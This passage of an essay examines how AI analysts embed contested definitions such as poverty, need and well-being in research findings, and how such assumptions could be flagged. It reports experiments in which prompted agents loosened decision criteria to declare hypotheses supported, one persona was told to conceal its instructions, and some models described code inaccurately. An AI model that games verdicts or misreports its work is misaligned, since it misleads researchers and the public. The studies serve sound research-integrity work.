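# Flagging value presuppositions in research findings produced by AI

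## Research claims that contain value judgements

Many findings in the social and health sciences depend on a definition that contains a value judgement. To report that a policy reduced poverty, improved health or raised well-being, a researcher has to decide what counts as being poor, healthy or well, and people disagree about that for moral and political reasons as well as technical ones. Philosophers of science have argued over such claims for decades. AI systems now carry out whole data analyses, from raw data to written conclusion, and choose many of the definitions along the way. An AI analyst is a system used in this way, and a value presupposition is a value judgement that a definition assumes. Flagging a value presupposition means attaching a statement to the finding that names the presupposition, the choice made and at least one alternative.

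Suppose five households have incomes of 5, 9, 12, 20 and 40 before an anti-poverty programme and 7, 11, 20, 30 and 60 after it. If poverty means an income below a fixed line of 10, the number of poor households falls from two to one. If it means an income below 60% of the median, the line rises from 7.2 to 12 and the number of poor households rises from one to two. With some other lines, the number doesn't change.

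| Poverty line | Poor before | Poor after |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 2 (incomes 5 and 9) | 1 (income 7) |
| Fixed at 8 | 1 (income 5) | 1 (income 7) |
| 50% of the median (6, then 10) | 1 (income 5) | 1 (income 7) |
| 60% of the median (7.2, then 12) | 1 (income 5) | 2 (incomes 7 and 11) |

Every row is calculated correctly from the same ten numbers. The results differ because the household that goes from 9 to 11 rises above the fixed line at 10 but drops below the 60% line, since the median grew faster than its income. No fixed line could show poverty rising here, because every household gained, and no line set as a share of the median could show it falling, because no household's income rose relative to the median. So the direction of the result depends on whether poverty means having too little to buy certain necessities or falling too far behind what is usual in one's society. Official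 bodies use both definitions. The World Bank counts extreme poverty against a fixed amount of purchasing power, and the European Union's "at risk of poverty" line is 60% of national median income.

An AI analyst could compute only the first row and write "poverty fell". That would be true under the definition in the code, but the analyst would have chosen that definition for the reader, who would have no way of knowing there was a choice.

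### Thick concepts and mixed claims

Poverty is what philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call a thick concept, which means that it both describes and evaluates. "Good" and "right" are thin by comparison, because they evaluate something without describing it in much detail. Well-being is thick because it is good to have and involves something fairly specific, such as a certain amount of health and not being depressed or lonely. Health, freedom and unemployment (in the sense of being out of work against one's will) are also thick concepts.

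Thick concepts become a problem for science when they turn up as variables. The Cambridge philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls the resulting claims "mixed" and defines them by two conditions, both of which a claim has to meet:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
2. The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement about the nature of that variable.

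"Prudential" here means concerning what is good for a person. The closing words of the second condition require the judgement to be about what poverty or well-being *is*, so thinking that poverty is bad, or worth studying, is not enough. "The programme reduced poverty" meets both conditions, because the word "poverty" introduces a value judgement. "The programme reduced the number of households with incomes under 10" meets only the first condition, although the same line of code could produce both sentences.

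Alexandrova takes most of her examples from research on well-being, where psychologists work with three conceptions. Some define well-being as a favourable balance of positive over negative emotion and measure it by sampling people's moods during the day. Others define it as life satisfaction and ask people for an overall verdict on how their lives are going. A third group defines it as flourishing, or good functioning, and asks about competence, relationships, achievement and meaning. One published claim is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Someone who puts up with an unpleasant drive so that she can live in a house she loves might score badly on mood but well on life satisfaction. More data about her will not settle whether the commute harms her well-being, because the answer depends on which conception of well-being one accepts.

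How a study defines well-being also limits what it can find. Alexandrova points out that psychologists who use life-satisfaction questionnaires cannot find that someone who complains constantly is doing well, and those who measure only emotion cannot find that a tortured artist is doing well, however warmly she endorses her own life.

Researchers still have to make value judgements after they have picked a conception. Alexandrova's essay *Value-Added Science* describes how this happens when a researcher measures life satisfaction. People may answer carelessly or insincerely, so the researcher tries to create conditions for serious reflection, and then has to decide what counts as serious. That decision is also a value judgement, but it is much harder to notice because it looks like a detail of survey design.

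Researchers can make these judgements without thinking about them. One scientist picks a measure because she believes it captures well-being better than the alternatives. Another uses the questionnaire that is standard in her research programme, and so inherits its founders' judgement. Alexandrova counts both scientists' claims as mixed. An AI analyst that adopts the most common measure in its training data seems more like the second scientist, but we can recognise its output as a mixed claim without settling what the system "believes".

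Values also enter science in ways that are worth distinguishing from mixed claims, such as by setting the research agenda. A government may pay for a study of poverty because it cares about the poor, but that motive doesn't determine how the study defines poverty, so the study could use either of the two poverty lines.

Values also affect how much evidence is enough, which philosophers discuss as inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because scientists rarely have certainty, they must decide when the evidence suffices to accept a hypothesis, and that this depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong (in the summary by Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor, in *Responsible AI for Research*). Fairly thin evidence may be enough to accept that a drug causes heart attacks, because the harm is so grave.

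Disagreement about how to define poverty is separate from uncertainty about the evidence. The incomes of the five households are known exactly, so there is no evidential threshold to set, but the disagreement remains. The usual statistical remedies (larger samples, confidence intervals, stricter significance tests) address uncertainty, so they can't resolve it.

### Inattention and imposition

Alexandrova defends the use of mixed claims in science against the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who wanted scientists to assert only what follows *if* one adopts a given definition. But she thinks mixed claims carry two dangers.

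Alexandrova uses the term "inattention" for scientists' failure to notice the value judgements they are making. Some economists treat people's willingness to pay for things as the definition of their well-being, so it seems to need no defence. Alexandrova reports a UK Treasury economist telling a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" When researchers present findings this way, readers receive a contested moral view with the authority of science behind it.

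Imposition is the more serious charge: scientists build into their work a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. Alexandrova's example is a proposal by economists, including Nobel laureates, to measure national well-being by the average balance of positive and negative emotions. Citizens might reasonably object that a nation's well-being also includes mutual trust, kindness, a sustainable way of life or justice.

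Her evidence for both dangers is cases like these. She concedes that there are no data on whether people who make mixed claims are more dogmatic than other scientists or more prone to wishful thinking. But the cases show that the mistakes happen, and at a level where they can affect policy.

The two dangers need different remedies. Stating a presupposition openly deals with inattention, but a government that announces it will measure well-being by mood alone has been perfectly open and may still be imposing. Having several definitions in circulation is not enough either. Research on well-being already has plenty of them, and scientists often choose among them for convenience, for good statistical properties or out of disciplinary habit, without anyone calling this a choice about values. Alexandrova therefore proposes three rules:

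1. Unearth: scientists should make explicit the value presuppositions in their methods and measures, and acknowledge that alternatives exist.
2. Check invariance: they should find out whether the claim still holds under the rival conceptions that people disagree about.
3. Consult: if it does not hold, they should put the choice of measure to a public deliberation that includes both experts and the people whose lives the research may affect.

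Some claims easily pass the invariance check. The evidence suggests that unemployment damages every aspect of a person's life, and if so, we can say that it harms well-being without first settling what well-being is. Claims about income are harder to settle because higher earnings predict a better evaluation of one's life but not better day-to-day emotion. Whether economic growth promotes well-being therefore depends on the measure, much as the result for the five households depends on the poverty line.

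Three proposals for research by AI correspond to Alexandrova's rules: labelling mixed claims, reporting results under rival definitions side by side, and letting the public deliberate over which definition to use. But Alexandrova wrote for human scientists, who can at least remember choosing a questionnaire. When an AI agent has written the code, the researcher whose name is on the paper may not know that there was a choice to make.

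### How far researchers rely on AI for analysis

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write and run analysis code on their own. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that regular use of them among surveyed quantitative social scientists doubled from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October. The first wave of the research, Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), covered 1,260 people, 81% of whom had used generative AI in their research. Regular use of coding agents varied widely by field, at 39% of economists, 25% of political scientists and 6% of public health researchers. Among those who used agents, 97% had AI write code for their quantitative analysis.

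These levels are probably too high for the profession as a whole. Anthropic sells Claude Code and recruited its respondents for a study that offered them access to it. Some of the rise may also come from the free accounts that 400 participants received.

Less specialised tools are even more common. APPAM's *2026 AI Survey* (2026), a spring poll by a professional association for policy researchers, found that 84% of 322 respondents had used a general AI assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year, and about two-thirds used AI tools at least weekly. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists across the sciences and found that nearly half used some form of AI every day.

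Figures on AI use do not show who chose the definitions. A researcher who tells an agent to count households with incomes under 10 has made the value judgement herself and delegated only the counting, while one who uploads the data and asks whether the programme reduced poverty has delegated the judgement too. Both would answer a survey about AI use in the same way. In some projects, the AI output is itself the poverty figure. Development economists have used AI models to estimate poverty from satellite images and mobile phone records, although Mussgnug and colleagues note that these predictions have rarely been applied in the real world.

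Hidden definitions were a problem long before AI, but AI adds to the problem partly by speeding up research. In a randomised trial, Anthropic gave some social scientists two months of Claude Code and compared them with a control group. Those with access were more likely to use AI for data cleaning (34% against 25%), analysis (42% against 35%) and robustness checks (39% against 28%). Data cleaning includes decisions such as whether a programme's own payments count as income, which could move a household across the poverty line. After six months, the group with access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers, so the acceleration is so far visible only at the start of the research process.

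Researchers who automate the whole process can already produce findings in large numbers. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a single AI workflow on the data and code behind 4,452 published economics articles. For 923 of them, the workflow developed a new extension of the analysis in line with the original article's goals and assumptions. This design is sensible for testing published work, but if the original article defined poverty or welfare in a contestable way, the extension is likely to carry that definition forward, possibly without anyone re-examining it.

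Value judgements in definitions may be harder to notice when one model supplies the same definition across hundreds of studies. Human teams studying poverty tend to define it differently because their training and politics differ, and a reader who notices the disagreement has at least a clue that a choice exists. With a single model, that clue may disappear, and the agreement may look like corroboration. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex test a hypothesis that human teams had already tested on the same data. A single run of an agent explored more of the possible analyses than a single human team did, but repeated runs of the same agent were, taken together, less diverse than the many human teams. The agents' estimates stayed within the human range. The study compared methodological choices in general, so it does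 not show how far definitions that contain value judgements converge. The agent may well be an improvement for someone reading one study, but someone reading across a whole literature sees less of where researchers could disagree.

Journals and professional bodies have so far concentrated on getting authors to disclose that they used AI at all, with modest success. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found that only 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 medical journals disclosed any AI use, although earlier studies had suggested that 28% to 76% of researchers use it. In the APPAM poll, 91% of respondents wanted clearer standards for disclosing the use of AI tools.

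Even a careful disclosure of AI use does not address the value judgements in a study. *Recipient Minus Donor Body Mass Index Difference and One-Year Graft Function*, a 2026 study of kidney transplants, states that ChatGPT generated Python code for the statistical analyses and that the authors reviewed the code, edited it where necessary and verified the results. Readers learn who wrote and checked the code, but not whether the function of the new kidney after one year is the right measure of a successful transplant, rather than, say, how well the patient is able to live.

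## The definitional choices AI analysts make and what their reports leave out

The best evidence on how AI analysts make choices comes from experiments that give many analysts the same data and question and compare their answers. The researchers mostly wanted to know how reliable the results were, so they looked at every kind of fork, meaning any point in an analysis with two or more defensible options. Some forks involve values, such as deciding what counts as support for the welfare state, and others don't, such as deciding how to calculate a standard error.

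### Human analysts and the immigration question

Two of the AI experiments reuse a question that social scientists had studied. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams of researchers the same international survey and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Survey respondents say whether the government should be responsible for jobs, health care, pensions, unemployment support, housing and reducing income differences. The teams could measure immigration as a stock (immigrants as a share of the population) or as a flow (the net change in that stock).

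The teams reported 1,253 statistical models. A little over half of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for stock and flow, so there were 89 conclusions. Of these, 23 were that the hypothesis was supported, 54 that it should be rejected and 12 that it couldn't be tested with these data. Breznau and colleagues coded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, but those decisions explained less than 3% of the variation in the estimates. The researchers' expertise and their views on immigration also explained little.

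In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one, because the data contained six measures of policy support and at least two of immigration. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that they had wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where a researcher has a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points seem right. The hypothesis "immigration reduces support for social policy" doesn't specify which policies or which measure of immigration, so every team had to choose both before running an analysis, and an AI analyst has to do the same.

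### Steering AI analysts through the prompt

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets to test three hypotheses. These were that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, that AI assistance makes programmers slower, and that people who watch more television news hold policy positions closer to the ideology they profess. Each analyst used one of four language models to analyze the data and write a report without human help.

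The prompt also gave each analyst one of five personas. One was a neutral statistician, one suspected the hypothesis was false, and one was convinced it was true. The fourth was told to search exhaustively for the most supportive analysis that was still defensible. The fifth was told the same in stronger terms, and was also told not to mention the exercise in its report.

The share of analysts who declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher under the fifth persona than under the sceptical one on the television data, and 66 points higher on the programming data. A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of each run and failed about a third of them, including more than half of those from the two personas told to search. Excluding the failed runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. Simply believing or doubting the hypothesis made only a modest difference.

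Bertran and colleagues fixed in advance the quantity every analyst should estimate, such as the difference in the probability of a red card. The analysts could still decide how to clean the data, which control variables to include and what kind of model to fit. So most of the spread in their answers came from choices other than how to define the outcome.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, left the definitions open. They gave Claude Code agents four questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, coffee affects health, social media affects teenagers' mental health, and the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposed personas, each a short paragraph of belief followed by an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. They did not ask for a particular result in either persona. Each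 agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, looking at the results after every round, and then chose one of the hundred models as its main finding. There were 20 agents for each persona, and so 160 reports in total.

On the immigration question, agents estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share rises by one point. The average estimates of the pro-immigration and anti-immigration agents differed by 0.020, or two percentage points. The gap between human teams with opposed views was 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries and survey years, which left no real relationship to find, a gap of 0.008 still appeared.

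Agents with different personas started with nearly identical results and moved apart over the ten rounds. For example, two agents ran nearly the same simple regression and found a small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took this as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent suspected other differences between countries were responsible and added controls for them. A careful analyst might do either. At the end, agents also tended to pick a model that suited their persona better than the average model they had tried in the last round.

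An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and in a sample of 40, at least two of three human reviewers passed 31. But the reviewers saw only the chosen model, in about as much detail as a published paper would give, and were instructed not to fail an analysis because they preferred a different defensible measure. A pass therefore means that the chosen analysis was competent, but gives no information about the other 99 models, so Miao and colleagues propose a statistic, the m-value, that locates a reported result among the alternatives.

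The human half of the comparison is less reliable than the 72% figure suggests. It comes from *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), which reanalyzed data from the 73 teams and found that estimates followed researchers' views on immigration. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) traced that result to a coding error that had in effect dropped 80 data points from four teams, all of them contrary to the ideology hypothesis. With the error corrected, the effect of ideology is no longer statistically significant. The agents may therefore have reproduced 72% of an effect that doesn't exist among the human teams. The gap between the two groups of agents still needs explaining, because it doesn't depend on the human data.

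### Estimates and verdicts

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex the same immigration question and ran each agent 20 times under each of three prompts. The agents planned the analysis, wrote the code and gave a verdict on the hypothesis. They reported all their statistical models rather than just one they preferred, with an average of 53 per run for Claude Code and 18 for Codex.

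The first prompt was neutral. The second told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and that it favoured tougher immigration laws. The third told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
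| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Prior belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Instruction to seek support | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The prior belief changed which methods the agents used but barely changed their average estimates, which for both agents were −0.008 under the neutral prompt and −0.007 under the second. With 20 runs, chance could explain the small rise in supportive verdicts.

When Claude Code was instructed to seek support, its share of supportive verdicts rose from 10% to 90%, but its estimates hardly changed. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The agent instead changed how it got from its estimates to its verdict. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of the 20 plans stated a decision rule, for instance that the hypothesis counts as supported if at least four of the six survey items show a significant negative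 effect. Under the support-seeking prompt, only eight plans did, and at least ten of the twelve runs without a rule ended in support. The agent openly loosened its criteria in only three runs. In one, it called a result with a p-value of 0.10 supportive, although the usual threshold is 0.05.

Miao and colleagues found that a belief in the prompt moved the estimates, while Alizadeh and colleagues, using the same survey and nearly the same question, found that it did not. The most likely reason is that the two studies counted different things as an agent's result. Miao and colleagues compared the single models that agents picked out of a hundred. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged everything an agent reported, and a preference for one model that suited the belief would barely change an average over 53 models.

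This can't be the whole explanation, because in Miao and colleagues' experiment the models that agents merely tried also diverged. The ten rounds may have contributed. Each round began with the instruction "Recall your perspective on this research question", and by then the agent could see which of its earlier choices had given results that fit its perspective. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposed beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, which we would expect to produce a smaller difference. The studies also used different versions of Claude, though Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps when they switched to Codex. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

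The results of Bertran and colleagues fit this reading, since they also found that a belief had little effect by itself while orders to search had a large effect. A stated belief seems to matter mainly when an agent analyses the data repeatedly and then reports a favourite result. Many ordinary research projects probably fit that description, since a researcher with known opinions works with an agent for several weeks and publishes one main result.

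### Which of these forks involve values

Most of this evidence is about analytic choices in general, so it bears on value choices only indirectly. In the immigration studies, for example, only some of the analytic choices are value choices.

| Fork | Some of the options | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Which policies count as social policy | One of the six, several, or all | What one thinks the welfare state is for |
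| How to combine them in a scale | Equal or unequal weights | The same, and how closely the answers go together |
| How to measure immigration | Stock or flow | Which hypothesis one wants to test |
| Which countries to include | With or without Eastern Europe | How widely the claim should apply |
| When to declare the hypothesis supported | Four significant results out of six, or one | How much evidence is enough |
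| How to calculate standard errors | Grouping people by country, or by country and year | Statistical theory |

The first two rows come closest to value presuppositions. Suppose immigration lowers support for public housing and unemployment benefits by two points each, raises support for health care and pensions by two points each, and does not change support for the other two items. A scale that averages all six items shows no effect. Someone who thinks the welfare state exists mainly to protect the poor might average only housing and unemployment benefits and find that support falls by two points. Someone who thinks it exists to provide services everybody uses might average only health care and pensions and find that support rises by two points. More data would not settle which scale is right.

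"Support for social policy" is a milder case than poverty, since the term mostly describes what people think. But the choice of welfare outcome does affect the results. When Miao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a model would give a positive or a negative estimate, that choice was among the most useful predictors.

Alizadeh and colleagues also found a hint that AI analysts agree with one another on this choice more than people do. The composite scale was the only outcome on which both agents' estimates clearly differed from the human teams' estimates. The researchers think the agents tended to build the scale from a more uniform set of items, while the human teams combined items in various ways according to their theories. They inferred this from the estimates for one scale in one study, but it is the closest these experiments come to evidence that AI analysts converge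 on a definition.

In contrast, the bottom row of the table is purely technical. Two people with opposing politics could settle how to calculate the standard errors by consulting a statistician. The row above it involves values, but only through inductive risk. The change in Claude Code's verdicts occurred in that row and didn't require changing any definitions.

The choice between stock and flow measures is the hardest to classify. It had the largest effect in Miao and colleagues' data. Using a stock measure cut the odds of a positive estimate to about a ninth, and using a flow measure raised them about fivefold. Neither measure contains a value judgement about what immigration is, but the pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using flows, which favoured their side. Political preferences can evidently affect results through a choice between neutral options, and a flag for value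 presuppositions wouldn't catch that.

The agents could disagree without choosing different definitions. Miao and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the outcome fixed as a composite scale and immigration fixed as the stock, and the two personas still produced different results. We therefore can't read the 72%, or the 34 to 66 points in Bertran and colleagues' study, as a measure of how much value choices matter. The studies do show that competent-looking AI analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions, and that a reader who sees only one analysis can't tell that another contradicts it.

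Forks may also matter less in fields where people agree on what to measure. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, had AI agents reproduce 20 published papers based on a large US cancer registry, then change one analytical choice at a time to see whether the conclusions held. Of the 579 findings the agents fully reproduced, they marked 55 (9.5%) as open to a major change. Experts looked at ten of these cases and judged that nine did not show that a defensible alternative choice would change the finding in a way that mattered, and that the tenth needed more review.

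This may be partly because the number of deaths from a cancer leaves less room for disagreement than support for the welfare state does. The test was also undemanding because it varied one choice at a time, whereas the direction of a result in the immigration data depended on combinations of choices. Still, it provides a useful contrast to the social science results and a reason not to assume that every finding would change under another analyst.

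### What the reports disclose

Readers can allow for a choice only if the report mentions it, and human researchers do not always mention theirs. In a second experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents to reproduce 72 published estimates from an earlier article on immigration and social policy. Working from the article's description of its methods, the agents exactly matched about 1% of the estimates or fewer. With the original code, they matched all of them. Four decisions were missing from both the article and its supplement, including how to code self-employment for people outside the labour force and how to fit education codes that differed between survey waves into the article's three categories.

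Better documentation seems to help. When Bertran and colleagues gave their AI analysts one human team's written specification for studying the football data, the estimates clustered around that team's. They argue that researchers should publish the prompts as well as the code and data. Otherwise, someone reading the fifth persona's report, for example, would not know what instructions the agent had been given.

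AI analysts can also miss a change of definition. In *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst*, the British research foundation Nesta describes giving Claude administrative spreadsheets in which the method of reporting had changed partway through the series, and telling it to deal with any such changes as appropriate. Every run produced a clean dataset, but the earlier and later figures were not comparable in any of them. About 20% of runs succeeded when the prompt gave the year of the change, and all of them succeeded when it explained the change in definition. If the series had counted poor households, a reader might have mistaken the new definition for a jump in poverty.

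Nesta also found that what Claude reported could depend on the programming language. When asked for the average effect of some features of a survey, Claude gave effects for individuals whenever it worked in R and effects for the whole population when it worked in Python, apparently because of the most popular software in each language. Both quantities are legitimate, but nobody had asked which one the research question needed. Nesta gives few details of the tests, such as the number of runs, but reports that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, did no better.

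*ACORN* (2026), a proposed set of reporting norms for research done with AI agents, lists agents' undeclared assumptions among the risks of such research. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, measured how common one type of undeclared assumption is. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, health care and employment, and collected 9,240 responses. They used another AI model to score both the code and the explanation that came with it, and checked a sample of the scores by hand.

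The task was easy to get wrong. In child welfare, for example, hotline workers decide which reports about children to investigate, and they want to know how likely a child is to be reported again *if nobody steps in*. But the records include children who were investigated and perhaps helped as a result. Suppose 100 children look alike on paper and the agency investigated 50 of them. Within six months, 10% of those 50 were reported again, compared with 40% of the other 50. A model trained on all 100 would put the risk at 25%, rather than the 40% seen without an investigation, and the children who benefited most from help would look the safest.

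The remedy is to train only on the children the agency left alone. In symbols, if *X* is what the records show about a child, *T* = 0 means no investigation, *Y* is the recorded outcome and *Y*(0) is the outcome without an investigation, then the remedy relies on

E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0].

The left side is the risk that hotline staff want to know, and the right side is what the data can supply. The two are equal only under certain assumptions, mainly that among children with the same records, the agency's decision was unrelated to how much danger they were in. If workers heard something alarming on the phone that never reached the database, the children they left alone were safer than their records suggest, and the model will underestimate the risk for everyone else.

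With no hint about the problem, the first set of models never solved it in child welfare or health care. Newer models solved it in 23% of child welfare responses and 2% of health care responses. One version of the prompt gave the solution, which was to train only on people who had not received the intervention. Nearly all the responses then had correct code, but among those, only 13 of 534 (2.4%) from the first set of models and 95 of 450 (21.1%) from the newer ones named any of the assumptions the solution depended on.

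The newer models differ widely, which their average doesn't show. In child welfare, Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of its 30 responses, while the other four newer models together did so in 25 of 120. Leaving out the assumption is evidently not inevitable for current models.

These figures come from single replies to a request for code, so a full research report might include more. The prompt also prescribed the method, and a model might reasonably leave the person who chose the method to defend it. But the omitted assumption is standard in statistics, with a name and a textbook treatment. Value presuppositions have no equally standard place in a report, so models probably don't volunteer them more often, though Zhang and Coston did not test this.

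They did compare what the models wrote about the problem with what their code did. Without a hint, the newer models wrote that past decisions had affected the outcomes but produced code that failed to account for this in 57% of child welfare responses, 40% of health care responses and 14% of employment responses. In 109 of these 167 responses, the explanation included an explicit warning that the code did not estimate what would happen without the intervention. This is a form of disclosure, and it makes the failure less serious because a reader who noticed the warning would know not to use the predictions for that purpose.

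Some responses were misleading because they claimed to estimate the right quantity when the code did something else, or because they described the code inaccurately. When the prompt explained the setting, 8.1% of the older models' responses were misleading, compared with 2 out of 1,350 from the newer models. Nesta found a similar case, where Claude's description of a method sounded reasonable but the code did not implement the method. A clear, confident statement about an analysis can be wrong, and the same would apply to a statement about values.

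Zhang and Coston did not score the choice in their study that most resembles a value presupposition, the use of cost to measure need. Their health care data record how much each patient cost, but the purpose of the exercise was to find the patients with the greatest need. Need is a thick concept, and measuring it by cost counts patients as needing little if the health system spends little on them. One widely used algorithm measured need this way, and Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. An AI's response could train a model on the right patients, name the statistical assumptions and describe its code faithfully without mentioning that cost was standing in for need. The person using the AI may not raise it either, since in an Anthropic experiment that Zhang and Coston cite, 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent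 favoured.

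## What a flag has to say

An AI analyst that uses patients' past costs to measure how much care they need could tell readers this in a few sentences. A complete flag has five parts, shown here for that case and for the five households.

| Part | Need for health care | Poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Term | "Need" | "Poverty" |
| Operationalisation | What the patient's care has cost so far | Income below 10 |
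| Value judgement | Patients need what the health system already spends on them | To be poor is to have too little to buy certain necessities |
| Live alternative | Number of chronic illnesses, if need depends on how sick someone is | Income below 60% of the median, if being poor is falling too far behind others |
| Effect on the result | Sick patients with low bills move up the list | A fall from two households to one becomes a rise from one to two |

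Most of what a flag has to say follows from Alexandrova's rule that scientists should unearth their presuppositions. She thinks one sentence in a methods section is sometimes enough to state the presupposition. But scientists should also acknowledge that people who prefer another definition disagree with them about values, not just about which measure is convenient. A flag should name the live alternatives, meaning those that informed people actually defend. It should also state how the choice affects the result, a requirement that comes from Alexandrova's invariance check. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the disagreement matters for this finding.

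Getting from a term to an operationalisation usually takes two steps. *Thick Concepts and Impartiality* (Risjord, Khalifa and Millson, 2025) illustrates them with research on residential segregation. "Segregation" has several meanings in everyday speech, and in 1988 the sociologists Massey and Denton distinguished five of them, such as how unevenly a minority is spread across a city and how far it is confined to the centre. Researchers then need a formula to measure each one on a scale from 0 to 1. Massey and Denton called a group "hypersegregated" if it scored at least 0.6 on four of the five, because they thought the harms of each kind of segregation made the others worse. By that definition, Black residents were hypersegregated in 29 metropolitan areas in 2000, but only six of those areas scored above 0.6 on all five.

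A flag on the figure of 29 should therefore include the reason four of the five kinds of segregation are enough for an area to count, and the fact that requiring all five would reduce the count to six. It can usually leave out the choice of formula, because people who agree on what unevenness is can compare formulas on technical grounds.

### Flags for "poverty fell"

A good flag for the five households might read:

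> Poverty fell from two households to one. We counted a household as poor if its income was below 10, which treats poverty as having too little to buy certain necessities. Others understand poverty as falling too far behind the rest of society. By a common measure of that, an income below 60% of the median, poverty rose from one household to two.

A worse one would be:

> Poverty is a contested concept, and other definitions may give different results.

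An author could paste this flag into any study of poverty without reading the study. It doesn't give the definition of poverty the study used, the rival definition, or how much the finding differs between them, so a reader can only trust the finding a little less.

The next example looks much better, but it is more misleading:

> We counted a household as poor if its income was below 10. We also tried a stricter line of 8, and the number of poor households did not change.

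Both sentences are true, and they include an alternative and its effect. But the two lines use the same idea of poverty, so a reader would conclude that the programme either reduced poverty or had no effect on it. The analyst could try twenty more fixed lines without finding the rise. The alternative has to come from a different value judgement, and an analyst who never writes down the original judgement is likely to miss this.

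### Statements that resemble flags

Research papers already contain several kinds of statement that could be mistaken for a flag. A margin of error is the easiest to distinguish from one, because it describes uncertainty about the evidence and doesn't address the definition.

Readers might learn from a conflict-of-interest notice that the ministry running the programme paid for the study. They would then have a reason to look for slanted choices but wouldn't know where to look, and an analyst with no conflict of interest still has to pick a poverty line.

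Authors can also declare their own values, for instance that they favour redistribution, but this doesn't settle which line they used. One supporter of redistribution might choose a fixed line to show that the programme worked, and another might choose a relative line to argue for a bigger programme. Nagel discussed such declarations in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, part of his 1961 book *The Structure of Science*. He thought them worthwhile but close to "a counsel of perfection", because people are unaware of many of their own assumptions. Flags have the same weakness, but a second person can still find a definition in the analysis, such as the code that compares income with 10, and ask why it is there. A declaration of values is much harder to check.

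A bare definition in the methods section comes closest to a flag, because it gives the term and how it was measured. Specialists may be able to work out the rest, but other readers often can't, because a definition can look purely factual. Early in the pandemic, Public Health England counted any death after a positive Covid-19 test as a Covid death. It later counted only deaths within 28 days of a positive test. Neither rule mentions values, but the agency's director of health improvement, John Newton, explained that it had chosen the original rule to avoid underestimating deaths, which means it preferred counting too many to counting too few.

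### Whether an "if" removes the value judgement

A much shorter statement, such as "If poverty means income below 10, poverty fell", might seem sufficient as a flag. This kind of conditional restatement has the form "if T is measured as O, then C", where T is the thick concept, O is the operationalisation and C is the finding.

The idea comes from a distinction Nagel drew between two things that people call value judgements. A physiologist who examines an animal's blood and concludes that it is anaemic has to judge whether the red cell count is far enough below normal. Nagel called this a characterising judgement, and Alexandrova calls it "estimating". If the physiologist adds that anaemia is a bad condition, she makes an appraising judgement. She can make the first judgement without the second. Nagel held that social scientists can do the same, even with words like "cruel" that normally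 express disapproval.

Applied to mixed claims, the argument runs as follows:

1. Judging that something meets a standard does not commit anyone to endorsing the standard.
2. A conditional restatement only reports what follows if one adopts a certain standard.
3. So a scientist can assert it without endorsing any view of what poverty is.
4. Scientists can restate every mixed claim in this way.
5. So they can report all their findings without making value judgements.

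The example of the five households shows why this is attractive. "If poverty means income below 10, poverty fell" and "if poverty means income below 60% of the median, poverty rose" are both true. People who disagree about poverty can accept both sentences and argue about the definitions instead.

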